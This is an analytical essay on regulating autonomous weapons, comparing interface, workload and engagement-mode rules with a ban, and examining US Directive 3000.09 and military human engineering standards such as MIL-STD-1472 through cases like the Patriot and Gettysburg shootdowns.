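Evidence about compliance has to come from armed forces at war. Since 1987, US law has forbidden ballistic missile defences from using lethal force "except by affirmative human decision". According to Bode and Watts, nobody has defined that phrase, and the Army has treated having a person at the console as almost enough to satisfy it. Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot, thinks the law has barely affected how the Army builds and operates air defences. But because the law is so vague, this case is stronger evidence against vague rules than against precise ones.

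The claim about remaining harm depends on all the others, and a simple formula shows how:

$$H_{\text{rule}} = H_0\,(1 - d\,f\,c)$$

Here $H_0$ is the number of wrongful deaths with neither remedy, $d$ is the share that comes from design, workload, training and modes, $f$ is the fraction of those deaths that the rules prevent when militaries follow them, and $c$ is the share of cases in which militaries follow them. Suppose, for illustration, that $d$ is 0.8, $f$ is 0.7 and $c$ is 0.6. The product is about 0.34, so about two-thirds of the deaths remain, even though each claim is more true than false. If all three values are 0.9, 27% of the deaths remain. Real accidents have several causes at once, so nobody could measure $d$ this precisely.

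The comparison requires an estimate of the harm under a ban as well as $H_{\text{rule}}$. The harm under a ban includes harm to people the banned weapons would have protected, harm caused by states that cheat, and harm from soldiers' mistakes with other weapons. Those mistakes are common. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and another that it caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Neither estimate shows how an autonomous weapon would have performed there.

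### Three specimen rules

A rule about the interface might read: "The console must always show the engagement mode, the state of every sensor, the software's confidence in each classification and the measurements behind it." Puscas recommends much of this. The interface should let operators watch and override the system, and also help them predict what it will do next. It should therefore show the current mode and the limits within which the automation works, and help the operator take back manual control.

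A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate. Of the tracks that the software labels as missiles with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be missiles. Engineers can check this on a test range, but the figures may become inaccurate when a new enemy flies unfamiliar aircraft, and nothing on the screen would show the change.

Showing operators why the software acts is harder than showing them which mode it is in. Puscas distinguishes explanations given after the event from a live view of the software's actions. The former can correct a crew's idea of how the software works, but the latter is arguably more useful in combat. Explanations can also add to what the operator has to understand. Puscas warns that a demand for "clear" interfaces can draw attention to colours and font sizes. Many specialists believe that a simple screen merely hides a weapon's complexity from its users. If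 the software keeps learning after delivery, it may behave differently in the field from the version the crew trained on, so the rule would have to cover updates.

A workload rule might bar any operator from having more than two engagement decisions open at once. Only trials with crews could establish the right number. The rule would also have to specify what happens when a third missile arrives. The battery could pass the decision to another operator, if there is one. Otherwise it must either fire without approval, which defeats the purpose of the limit, or let the missile through.

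A limit on decisions would also fail to address the mistakes operators make when they have too little to do. Bode and Watts report an Army review's finding that a lack of vigilance, caused by too few tasks, was a key factor in the Patriot shootdowns. Puscas describes a suggestion from a British defence ministry think tank that interfaces should keep operators busy searching for defined objects or exploring anomalies. Mica Endsley, an expert she interviewed, thinks the tasks have to be meaningful. Prompts to check the system's status would more easily pass an inspection than keep an operator alert during a quiet night.

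As automation becomes more reliable, the people supervising it become less likely to notice when it fails and less able to take over. Researchers call this the automation conundrum. Improving the software can therefore make the human check worse, so a standard would need to test the crew and the machine together.

A rule about engagement modes might make automatic mode lawful only against incoming missiles of named types, and only for a period that a commander has set. In every other case, including whenever the software is uncertain, the launcher would have to hold fire until a human approves.

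The difficulty is describing the named types to a computer. Bode and Watts report that the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado criticized Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. The Army had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, not on those that Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria might have excluded the Tornado. But if the criteria are too narrow, the software will miss a real missile that flies slightly slower than expected or comes from an unusual angle. Even with a better screen, the rule-makers would have to choose how many missed missiles to accept for each friendly aircraft saved.

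### Matching control to the weapon and the mission

These sample rules suit an air-defence battery but would be a poor fit for a drone that searches for tanks. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, propose "if-then" rules to handle such differences. The "if" part describes the mission, where the weapon will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of human control the law would require for that use. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. In a fuller version of the model, the two levels with the most human control are the default, and states can agree on exceptions.

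| Level | Who does what | When the fuller model would permit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects and engages the target | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a human chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve the attack | By agreed exception, for example against people or crewed vehicles in a desert or at sea with no civilians present |
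| 4 | Software selects and engages, and a supervising human can stop it | By agreed exception, for purely defensive use against objects such as incoming shells |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless limits of time and place are so tight that the choice of target is really the human's |

Level 3 corresponds to semi-automatic mode and level 4 to automatic mode. Under the default, even a Patriot crew that approved every shot at an aircraft would need an agreed exception, because the software would have chosen the target. At level 2 the operator has to compare several candidates, which should make it harder to press "yes" out of habit, though a badly ordered list could steer her choice just as effectively.

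The model also requires understandable displays and training in the weapon's limits, as a design standard would. But it would prohibit almost all weapons at level 5, however good their interfaces were. Its weak point is the "where" part, because a commander may start a mission in empty desert and find a refugee convoy there an hour later. Long loitering times, learning software and swarms are therefore grounds for more human control under the model.

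### Should states certify the weapon instead of its operator?

Opponents of a ban differ in how much they trust the operator. The US government gives the operator a central role. In its working paper for the UN talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), it described the key issue as ensuring that machines carry out what commanders and operators intend. It called for practical steps to reduce unintended engagements and to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

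That supports the aims of an interface standard, but not necessarily a new international law to enforce them. A year earlier, the United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) had called the existing law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons. A supporter of binding rules still needs to explain why states would not simply write their own.

M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would move the main safeguard away from the operator. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition and often requires people to do more than they can. In 1994, American F-15 pilots in full control of their weapons shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. One government investigation counted 130 human errors.

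Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. Senior officials would certify that a target is lawful and specify under what conditions. Engineers would then have to prove, in rigorous tests, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than humans do in similar circumstances. She thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. She considered computer vision in 2019 too unreliable for moving targets, so humans had to stay in control, and she admitted that engineers did not know how to test such software for unforeseen conditions. She also wanted to end American arms makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

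Cummings's tests are an alternative to an interface standard as much as to a ban. A weapon could pass them without having any operator during the attack, so nobody would need a better screen. But an interface standard could approve a console whose software recognises targets poorly, as long as the operator can see that it does.

Heller endorses certification and goes further, arguing that someone who supervises an autonomous weapon has the same biases as a soldier and is also prone to the misplaced trust and lapses of attention already seen in air-defence crews. He cites research in which neither expertise nor teamwork stopped people from trusting automation too much. He expects those who program and activate a weapon to decide better because they decide before the battle, with time to think and consult.

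Heller doubts that anything can make real-time supervision reliable. If he is right, that damages the argument for interface rules as well as the case for a ban. But one of Cummings's examples counts against Heller's confidence in early decisions. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Planners had relied on faulty maps, and their review failed to catch the mistake. Such missions usually take days or weeks to plan, so the mistake was made in the calm conditions that Heller recommends.

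Early decisions also depend on the battlefield staying as the planners imagined it. Heller replies that machines need only do better than humans, not perfectly. He expects that they eventually will do better, but acknowledges that nothing guarantees it.

### Has practice already emptied human control of meaning?

Bode and Watts start from similar facts about operators and reach the opposite conclusion. They catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and studied in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. The debate usually treats air defences as harmless because crews use them against a limited set of targets in controlled areas. Bode and Watts argue that even in air defence, human control has become meaningless in some situations.

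They argue that operators cannot deliberate, given the speed and complexity of the task, and that the word "control" has come to mean less over the years as engineers automated more functions. Operators moved from directing an engagement to watching one, and lost the knowledge they would need to question it. When an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, it had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and, by Iran's account, could not reach its commanders.

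Bode and Watts also fear that if states accept this kind of supervision as normal, they can sign a treaty that requires human control and claim that their present practice already satisfies it.

They also add a detail about Patriot's limited reform that challenges the claim that militaries will change. The Army asked specialists at its research laboratory to secure human control of Patriot through a series of training tests, but did not carry out the tests as planned. It had the evidence, the experts and a strong motive to protect friendly pilots, and still did little. A supporter of design standards can answer that the Army was free to ignore the advice, and that a binding rule would remove that freedom. That may be so, but the Army would still be responsible for carrying out the rule.

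The study is limited as evidence about control in general because all four of its detailed cases are accidents, which cannot show how often operators succeed in stopping a bad engagement. Showing that states have designed these jobs badly is also far from showing that nobody could design them well.

Bode and Watts propose a remedy closer to a design standard than their title suggests. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system chooses targets, where it is weak and what is happening around them, and that they can scrutinise the machine's choices and abort an attack. Better displays, smaller workloads and longer training are the obvious ways to meet these conditions. Bode and Watts call rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea". Where nothing can meet the conditions, they want the law to ban the weapon.

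Heller objects that meaningless human control is a problem only if it leads to unnecessary deaths, and that removing the human could save lives. This is a serious objection for anyone who values human control only because it reduces errors, but many supporters of a ban value it for other reasons.

### Objections that do not depend on error

The UN Secretary-General has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable", according to Human Rights Watch (2019), which campaigns for a ban. On this view, killing a person by machine reduces her to a data point, which is wrong even if she is a lawful target and the shot is perfectly accurate. A better display cannot resolve this objection while the weapon is in automatic mode, because no person decides on that particular death. Requiring an operator's approval resolves it only if the operator actually considers the target.

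Heller replies that the same is true of much modern warfare. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet does not see its victims as individuals either, and someone about to die from a missile cannot tell whether a human chose her. He adds that people deserve protection from mistaken killing at least as much as from undignified killing. The comparison with bombers shows that critics who accept bombing are inconsistent, but not which of their two views they should give up. Heller also concedes that nobody can refute the basic moral premise.

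The accountability objection is that it may be hard to convict anyone when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. Prosecutors normally have to prove that someone intended the crime or knew of it. A commander can say she did not foresee what the weapon would do, and the programmers, manufacturers and testers each played only a small part. Heller answers that courts can convict anyone who deliberately or recklessly misuses such a weapon. Commanders are also liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Orić case that prosecutors need not identify the individual culprit if they can show that he belonged to a group under the commander's control. Heller thinks the remaining gap in accountability is tiny, and that accidental killings by human soldiers often go unpunished too.

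Interface rules could help a little here, because a console that records what the operator saw would give investigators better evidence. But that evidence would not make anyone guilty if nobody acted with intent. The rules might even make blame less fair. Bode and Watts observe that operators at the bottom of the chain of command often take the blame for design failures, and an impressive screen would make it easier to say that they should have known.

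The foreword to a United Nations paper on these weapons warns that they could spread and appeal to "unsophisticated and unscrupulous non-State actors". An armed group that wants to kill civilians has no use for a console that helps it avoid them, and it would not obey a ban either. The best argument for a ban here is that if states did not develop and stockpile these weapons, there would be fewer for others to buy, steal or copy. How much difference this would make depends on whether a group could assemble a crude version from civilian parts.

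The same foreword suggests that autonomous weapons may lower the barriers to using force. Heller finds this the most persuasive objection. Governments, especially democratic ones, hesitate to start wars that will kill their own soldiers, and research he cites finds that the public also dislikes killing foreign civilians. A weapon that spares both makes war politically easier. Heller still rejects this as a reason for a ban, because it applies equally to any weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger, and because a ban would also put at risk the soldiers of a country defending itself. Good interfaces strengthen the objection, since a weapon that makes fewer mistakes is easier to use with public approval.

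### What success or failure of design rules would imply

If design rules made wrongful shootdowns rare, that would weaken only the part of the case for a ban that concerns errors at a working console. A state could still support a ban on weapons that target people, either to protect human dignity or to limit the weapons' spread. It could also ban weapons that operate beyond radio contact, where even an excellent console is of no use, and regulate the rest.

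If the rules failed because commanders waived the workload limits in the first week of a war, that would not show that a ban would hold, since the same commanders would be under the same pressure. On a battery with both modes, the crew could break a ban on automatic mode by flipping one switch. A ban is more likely to hold for a weapon that a state would first have to develop and build, because officials would have to break it in peacetime, over years and with many people involved.

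If operators cannot supervise a weapon in the time available, this would not show that a ban is the right aim. States could give up the weapon, as Bode and Watts propose for systems beyond human control, or they could drop the supervision if the weapon had passed its tests, as Heller prefers. To choose, they would need to know how the weapon performs without supervision, and they cannot learn that from studies of overloaded operators.

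## What does US policy already require of autonomous weapon interfaces?

The United States has had a written policy on the interfaces of autonomous weapons since 2012. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, binds everyone in the department, from the officials who buy a weapon to the commanders who use it. Anyone in the department who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must take it through a review by senior officials or show that it qualifies for an exemption. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The directive gives some idea of how a design standard works inside a large military.

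### Is the directive still in force?

The January 2023 version of the directive is the latest public one. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes it as the first major update since 2012. On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump ordered the Secretary of War (his administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline for the update was 3 September.

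As of early December 2026, the Pentagon is not known to have published a revision. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without making it public. There is also no public sign that it has suspended the 2023 version, which remains the best guide to current policy.

Trump's memorandum doesn't mention interfaces and gives little indication of how a revision would change the rules for them. It calls for AI that is reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct what a system does. It also tells the department to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would balance fast adoption against the danger that an enemy could manipulate weapons into causing friendly fire. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he objected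 to the "compressed" timetable.

### The three interface clauses

The 2023 US directive requires an interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators". As an example, the Pentagon added that year that the interface can clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. The tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown lacked this information.

But the word "trained" weakens the clause. The makers of a confusing console can argue that a properly trained crew would understand it. The Army gave its Patriot crews less training after 1991. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators in what the weapon can do, but the directive sets no minimum number of hours.

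The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status". The 2012 version used "traceable" instead of "transparent", and neither version defines its term. On a natural reading, the operator should be able to see the current mode and whether the sensors work. It is less clear whether "status" includes how confident the software is that a tracked object is a missile. A separate clause added in 2023 calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people could be engineers rather than the operator.

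Finally, the interface must provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The clause sets no time limit. The closest thing to one is the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that the operator be able to stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". For an interceptor that reaches its target in under a minute, that would require a very fast stop control and someone with the authority to use it.

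These clauses also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Most proposed bans would not prohibit these weapons. But the directive has no rule on workload, such as a limit on how many weapons one person may supervise or how many decisions she may face at once.

### How much human judgment is "appropriate"?

The interface clauses serve a broader requirement that every design allow the people who order or carry out an attack to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary doesn't define this phrase.

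The required judgment can come before the moment of firing. When officials first review a weapon, they check that people can exercise judgment in planning its use as well as in using it. A commander who carefully chooses the area and time of an attack might therefore satisfy the requirement without seeing any of the targets. Some flexibility is reasonable because weapons differ in the control they need, but it lets the officials who approve a weapon decide how much judgment is appropriate for it.

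US policy requires a design that *allows* judgment, so a console could comply even if tired crews approved every target the software suggested. A separate clause requires operators to use weapons with "appropriate care", but until the weapon is in service, a reviewer can't check whether they do.

### Testing

The directive counts human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" as failures of a weapon system, alongside jamming and software faults. Designers must therefore reduce design-induced errors just as they reduce malfunctions, but only to "acceptable levels". The Pentagon explains that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

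Developers must test every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and check for unexpected behaviour. The 2012 version of the directive required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would work as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. The newer wording is more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

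The rules on testing changes made after the initial trials also became looser. In 2012 the United States required developers to test every new operating state, such as an added mode. The 2023 text leaves the extent of this testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees realistic trials. The rule's effect now depends more on that office's staff size and independence.

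Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing, training and doctrine. As written, this rule forbids untested procedures like the standby arrangement that Army units improvised after the loss of the Tornado.

### What happens when communications fail?

The 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not start selecting targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 version has no such clause.

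The change is smaller than it looks. Even in 2012, a weapon that broke the rule could still go through the senior review. Under the 2023 text, a drone whose makers intend it to choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it needs that review. But the old clause required engineers to make sure that a drone would not do this, whatever they intended. The new text depends on how the makers intend the weapon to function, so it is less suited to catching a dangerous fallback that nobody planned.

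The directive still requires weapons to operate within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or request more input from the operator. If the radio link is down, it can only break off. But an autonomous weapon that loses its link while still inside the permitted area may go on attacking.

### A loitering munition goes through the review

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. A soldier using one might mark a ten-kilometre square on a map and set a limit of 40 minutes. The software would then search the square for one model of enemy tank and attack any it found without further approval from the soldier.

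Under the directive, an operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank is not a specific group. The makers therefore could not claim that the munition is semi-autonomous, and so exempt, on the grounds that the soldier had already selected all tanks of that model in the box. If scouts had seen a column of six tanks and the soldier had sent the munition after those six, it could have counted as semi-autonomous.

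The other exemptions don't help the makers either. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and engage only equipment, not people. This would probably cover a battery like Patriot in automatic mode. In 2023 the Pentagon added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons at all. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 update, said other policies already governed cyber systems.

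The munition therefore needs approval twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design gives people the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the interface, training and doctrine let people exercise it |
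| Interface | No separate check | It meets all three interface clauses |
| Wrong targets | The design and planned use take account of risks to anything that is not a target | Test results match the seriousness of a possible mistake, and engineers can quickly reprogram the software |
| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

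A working group supports the senior officials at both points. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. All must be government employees or serving members of the military.

The directive sets no pass mark for deciding whether an interface is readily understandable. Suppose the makers bring a trial to the second review in which 17 of 20 trained operators correctly predicted from the control screen what the munition would do next. The officials could reasonably decide that the interface meets the standard or that it doesn't.

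The makers could propose a munition with no radio link, since the directive does not require anyone to supervise an autonomous weapon after launch. They would still have to address the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. It is unclear whether a timer that disarms the munition would satisfy this principle.

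If the makers retrain the software to attack trucks as well, the munition will probably need both approvals again. The directive requires a new review when a weapon's targets, algorithms or operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved, and someone inside the department must decide what counts as substantial.

### Who can waive the review?

Any of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review for "urgent military need". The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that restriction, although a separate clause still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of all these weapons. After a waiver, the interface clauses would still apply to the imagined munition, but no senior official would have to check that it met them before soldiers used it.

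The directive does not specify how long a waiver lasts or require the department to publish it. A deputy secretary signed both versions of the directive, so the same office issues the rules and grants the waivers. The ground for a waiver, urgent need, is also a problem because it arises most often in wartime, when supporters of a ban expect standards to collapse.

### Has anyone ever used it?

No weapon is publicly known to have gone through the senior review, failed it or received a waiver. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) recounts that a 2019 Congressional Research Service report found no weapon known to have completed the review. In January 2023 an official declined to comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the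 Defense Department about whether any weapon had gone through the updated process.

The silence may mean that the reviews are secret or that the armed services have not asked to build such weapons. The services may also have kept weapons out of the review by classifying them as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 while the update was still pending, lends some support to this last explanation. It reports that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in service only because of doctrine and policy.

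The 2023 directive covers weapons with both kinds of mode, so some of these should need the review. But the exemption depends on whether a weapon has a mode in which it is "intended" to be autonomous, and the department can say it doesn't intend to use an autonomous capability that the software has. Officials must document each exemption, but they don't have to publish it.

### Who will test the weapons?

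A reorganization that began in 2026 may change who runs the tests. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems in July. On 30 September he created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* recommends watching the manager's office for tests during development, and a task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders were still setting deadlines for work on the command in early December.

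If these plans go ahead, the people who deploy a weapon may also judge whether it works, and they will have more reason than independent testers to pass it. But none of these reports indicates that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would lose his powers under the directive.

The project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand. They gave no date for operational testing, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot, wants developers to learn how people really use a console. Combat shows this, but a misleading display may cause a death before anyone discovers the problem.

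A memo can also quickly change how reviews work. In one issued in September, Hegseth told officials to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that he would not count a purchase as a success unless operators were trained to use the system lawfully and safely. The memo does not amend Directive 3000.09, but it pressures similar reviewers to work quickly.

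### Is this enforceable regulation?

One advantage of the directive is that it already binds one of the world's most powerful militaries, while a treaty does not yet exist. Another is that it applies to a weapon before formal development begins. By then a smaller programme has usually finished its preliminary design, but engineers can still change a console far more cheaply than after the final trials, when Hawley says it is often too late to make changes.

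The 2023 version also made the review easier to use. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that advocates and experts thought the new flowchart and working group had turned a vague process into a procedure officials could follow, without major new limits on development. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also credits the update with clarity rather than substantial change. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thinks the Pentagon designed it to get such weapons into service. These readings can all be true, because a clear procedure makes approval easier to get.

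Enforcement is much weaker, because everyone who reviews a weapon works for the department that wants it, and no outside inspector checks their decisions. The directive assigns an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous functions, so the Pentagon may have unpublished numbers. But those thresholds concern how well the autonomy performs, not whether an operator understands the screen. More detailed rules for displays would have to come from the military's separate engineering standards.

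The Gettysburg shootdown in December 2024 is a rough test of the interface clauses. The Pentagon had required clear feedback on system status for 12 years, yet the cruiser's crew did not know that their IFF equipment had failed. The ship's Aegis system was much older than the directive, and it is not publicly known whether anyone had checked its displays against the clauses. If nobody had, the rule did little for the older weapons that crews were using in combat.

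The department can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Suppliers cannot easily impose their own limits either. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In his June memorandum, Trump then told national security agencies to ensure that no company could block the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on.

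Congress could make the interface clauses harder to change by writing them into law. But the Army treated having a person at the console as almost enough to satisfy the 1987 law on missile defence. It could meet a legal duty to make interfaces "readily understandable" just as easily, unless the law also set a test that a bad interface would fail.

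## Do military human engineering standards shape the weapons that are built?

Besides Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon has detailed engineering standards for displays, controls and safety, some with numbers that a tester can check. But a contractor has to follow a standard only as far as the contract requires, and military programs have ignored these standards and bought confusing equipment. The safety standard dates from 2012 and has no method for software that learns from data, so it doesn't fit the newest weapons.

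### The four documents

MIL-STD-1472 sets design criteria, such as the size of letters on a screen. The edition in force as of June 2026, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1472 Revision H* (2020), is 456 pages long. MIL-STD-46855 covers the studies and trials through which a contractor works out what operators need. Its current edition is the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (2011), which the department confirmed in 2016 and 2020.

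Under MIL-STD-882, the system safety standard, engineers list the hazards that could lead to an accident, judge how likely and serious each accident would be, and reduce the risk until it is acceptable. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement issued in May, still refers to the 2012 version, MIL-STD-882E.

DoD Instruction 5000.95 covers human systems integration, the part of weapons acquisition that fits equipment to the abilities, numbers and training of its users. The Department of War's web page *Human Systems Integration*, which still cited the instruction in May 2026, lists seven areas, including human factors engineering, manpower, training and safety.

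For the imagined missile battery at the airfield, MIL-STD-1472 would govern the size of the word "automatic" on the screen. Under MIL-STD-46855, the contractor would study whether software or a person should decide to fire. A safety engineer using MIL-STD-882 would list "operator mistakes the mode" as a hazard. Human systems integration staff would ask whether the army has enough trained people to run the console.

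Training has the weakest coverage of the seven areas. *SAE International G-45 HSI Committee Process Standards at HSI and Domain Levels* (Stohr and Merriman, 2024) describes how an industry committee wrote standards for the areas that had none. When the committee asked training leaders across the armed services which standards their contracts used, the leaders named several sources but no single authoritative one. This gap is serious because inadequate training contributed to both the Patriot and the Gettysburg shootdowns.

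### What a testable rule looks like

Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022), in which the makers of a kit of screen components for space software audit their own product, reproduces many of the clauses on information systems. Three of them show how precise an interface rule can be:

- An error message must appear within 0.2 seconds after the system detects the error.
- If the computer needs more than one second to respond, it must tell the user that it is working. After ten seconds it must also show its progress.
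- Letters must cover an angle of at least 2.9 milliradians at the greatest distance from which anyone will read them.

The last rule means that letter height must be at least 0.0029 times the viewing distance. An operator 70 centimetres from the screen needs letters about 2 millimetres high, while a supervisor two metres away needs letters nearly 6 millimetres high. The minimum doubles for users in protective masks. A tester can check all this with a ruler and a stopwatch.

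Compliance is harder to measure for the clauses most relevant to the shootdowns. One of these clauses requires the system to present information so that users don't have to compute or translate it in their heads. An inspector could fail a display that shows only a series of altitudes and leaves the operator to work out whether an aircraft is climbing.

The clause on modes is weaker. The previous edition of the Department of Defense's *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012) required that users have information about the system's mode "at all times", either automatically or on request. The 2020 edition dropped "at all times" and requires only that the information be accessible. A console that shows the mode two menus down could pass, but an operator who wrongly believes her battery is in semi-automatic mode has no reason to open the menu. Another clause requires the system to display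 its mode when that mode is "special", but this might not have covered Patriot in 2003, because automatic mode was by then the default.

Users must also acknowledge any entry with irreversible or potentially destructive consequences before the system carries it out. This rule might have produced the warning that the Patriot crew lacked in 2003, but only if the designers had realized that "ready" could be a destructive command.

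The Astro audit also shows that "compliant" can mean very little. Astro's makers declared the kit compliant with a clause that says interfaces should minimize conditions that contribute to human error, but the clause gives no way to measure this. They marked the rules on letter size and on response times for fire-control systems "not applicable". This is reasonable because the makers of buttons and menus cannot know how far away an operator will sit, but it leaves those checks to whoever builds the finished console.

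### Following one requirement through a program

Suppose an official wants the battery's console to show the engagement mode at all times. The Department of Defense first requires studies that divide tasks among hardware, software and people, based on cost and operators' likely performance. The contractor must also estimate the consequences of ignoring a recommendation from the program's human engineering specialists.

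The Department of Defense's process standard, *MIL-STD-46855*, lets officials decide whether to require it, cite it as a guide or leave it out. They must consult human engineering specialists first, but they don't have to follow the advice.

Officials who apply MIL-STD-1472 "tailor" it, which means they choose the parts that go into the contract. The Department of Defense lets them choose individual paragraphs or even sentences. Under the 2012 edition, the government was supposed to do the tailoring. If it didn't, the contractor was to propose changes for the government to approve. Tailoring makes sense because a truck does not need the rule for displays that pilots read from an ejection seat. But it can also remove the requirement for a mode display, and a contractor on a fixed budget has a motive to propose that.

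Since 2021, the Pentagon has preferred to base such contracts on an industry standard for human systems integration. The latest edition, SAE International's *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), numbers every binding "shall" statement separately to make tailoring easier. The numbering could also help an inspector quickly see which requirements a program had dropped.

The Department of Defense requires equipment to meet the applicable MIL-STD-1472 criteria during design. Commercial and reused products must also meet the human engineering requirements, so buying a finished console is not supposed to avoid them.

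The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) calls for frequent, repeated checks with users under realistic conditions, so operators should try a console long before it is finished. But the official who approves a program's engineering plan can waive required elements of the plan, including the one on specialist engineering.

After a weapon is fielded, the program must update how it applies the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855* at each new phase or contract. For older weapons, the standard generally applies only to new designs and to the old interfaces they affect. Suppose an update replaces the battery's classification software but leaves the screen unchanged. The missile symbol looks the same, but it now appears for different objects. The new software arguably affects the screen, so the standard would cover it, but a manager who sees no change on the screen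 could easily treat it as exempt.

The mode display can therefore be dropped at several points without anyone breaking a rule. Congress has pushed for stronger management of this work. According to slides from the defence industry association NDIA, a House committee recommended that the Pentagon adopt a standard practice for human systems integration and update its older standards, and a 2019 law required an under secretary to coordinate the work across all acquisition programs. A Pentagon working group has also listed what the field needs, including career paths for specialists and tools for analysis early in a program. The list is evidence that the field lacks resources, but it doesn't show how many programs skipped the work.

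### Do operators get a say too late?

*Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) argues that the problem begins with how the armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" method, a contractor writes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the software, finishing each stage before starting the next. Operators try it only near the end. Hawley, the Army psychologist, also criticizes this late testing. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions that matter for safety are made in the concept stage.

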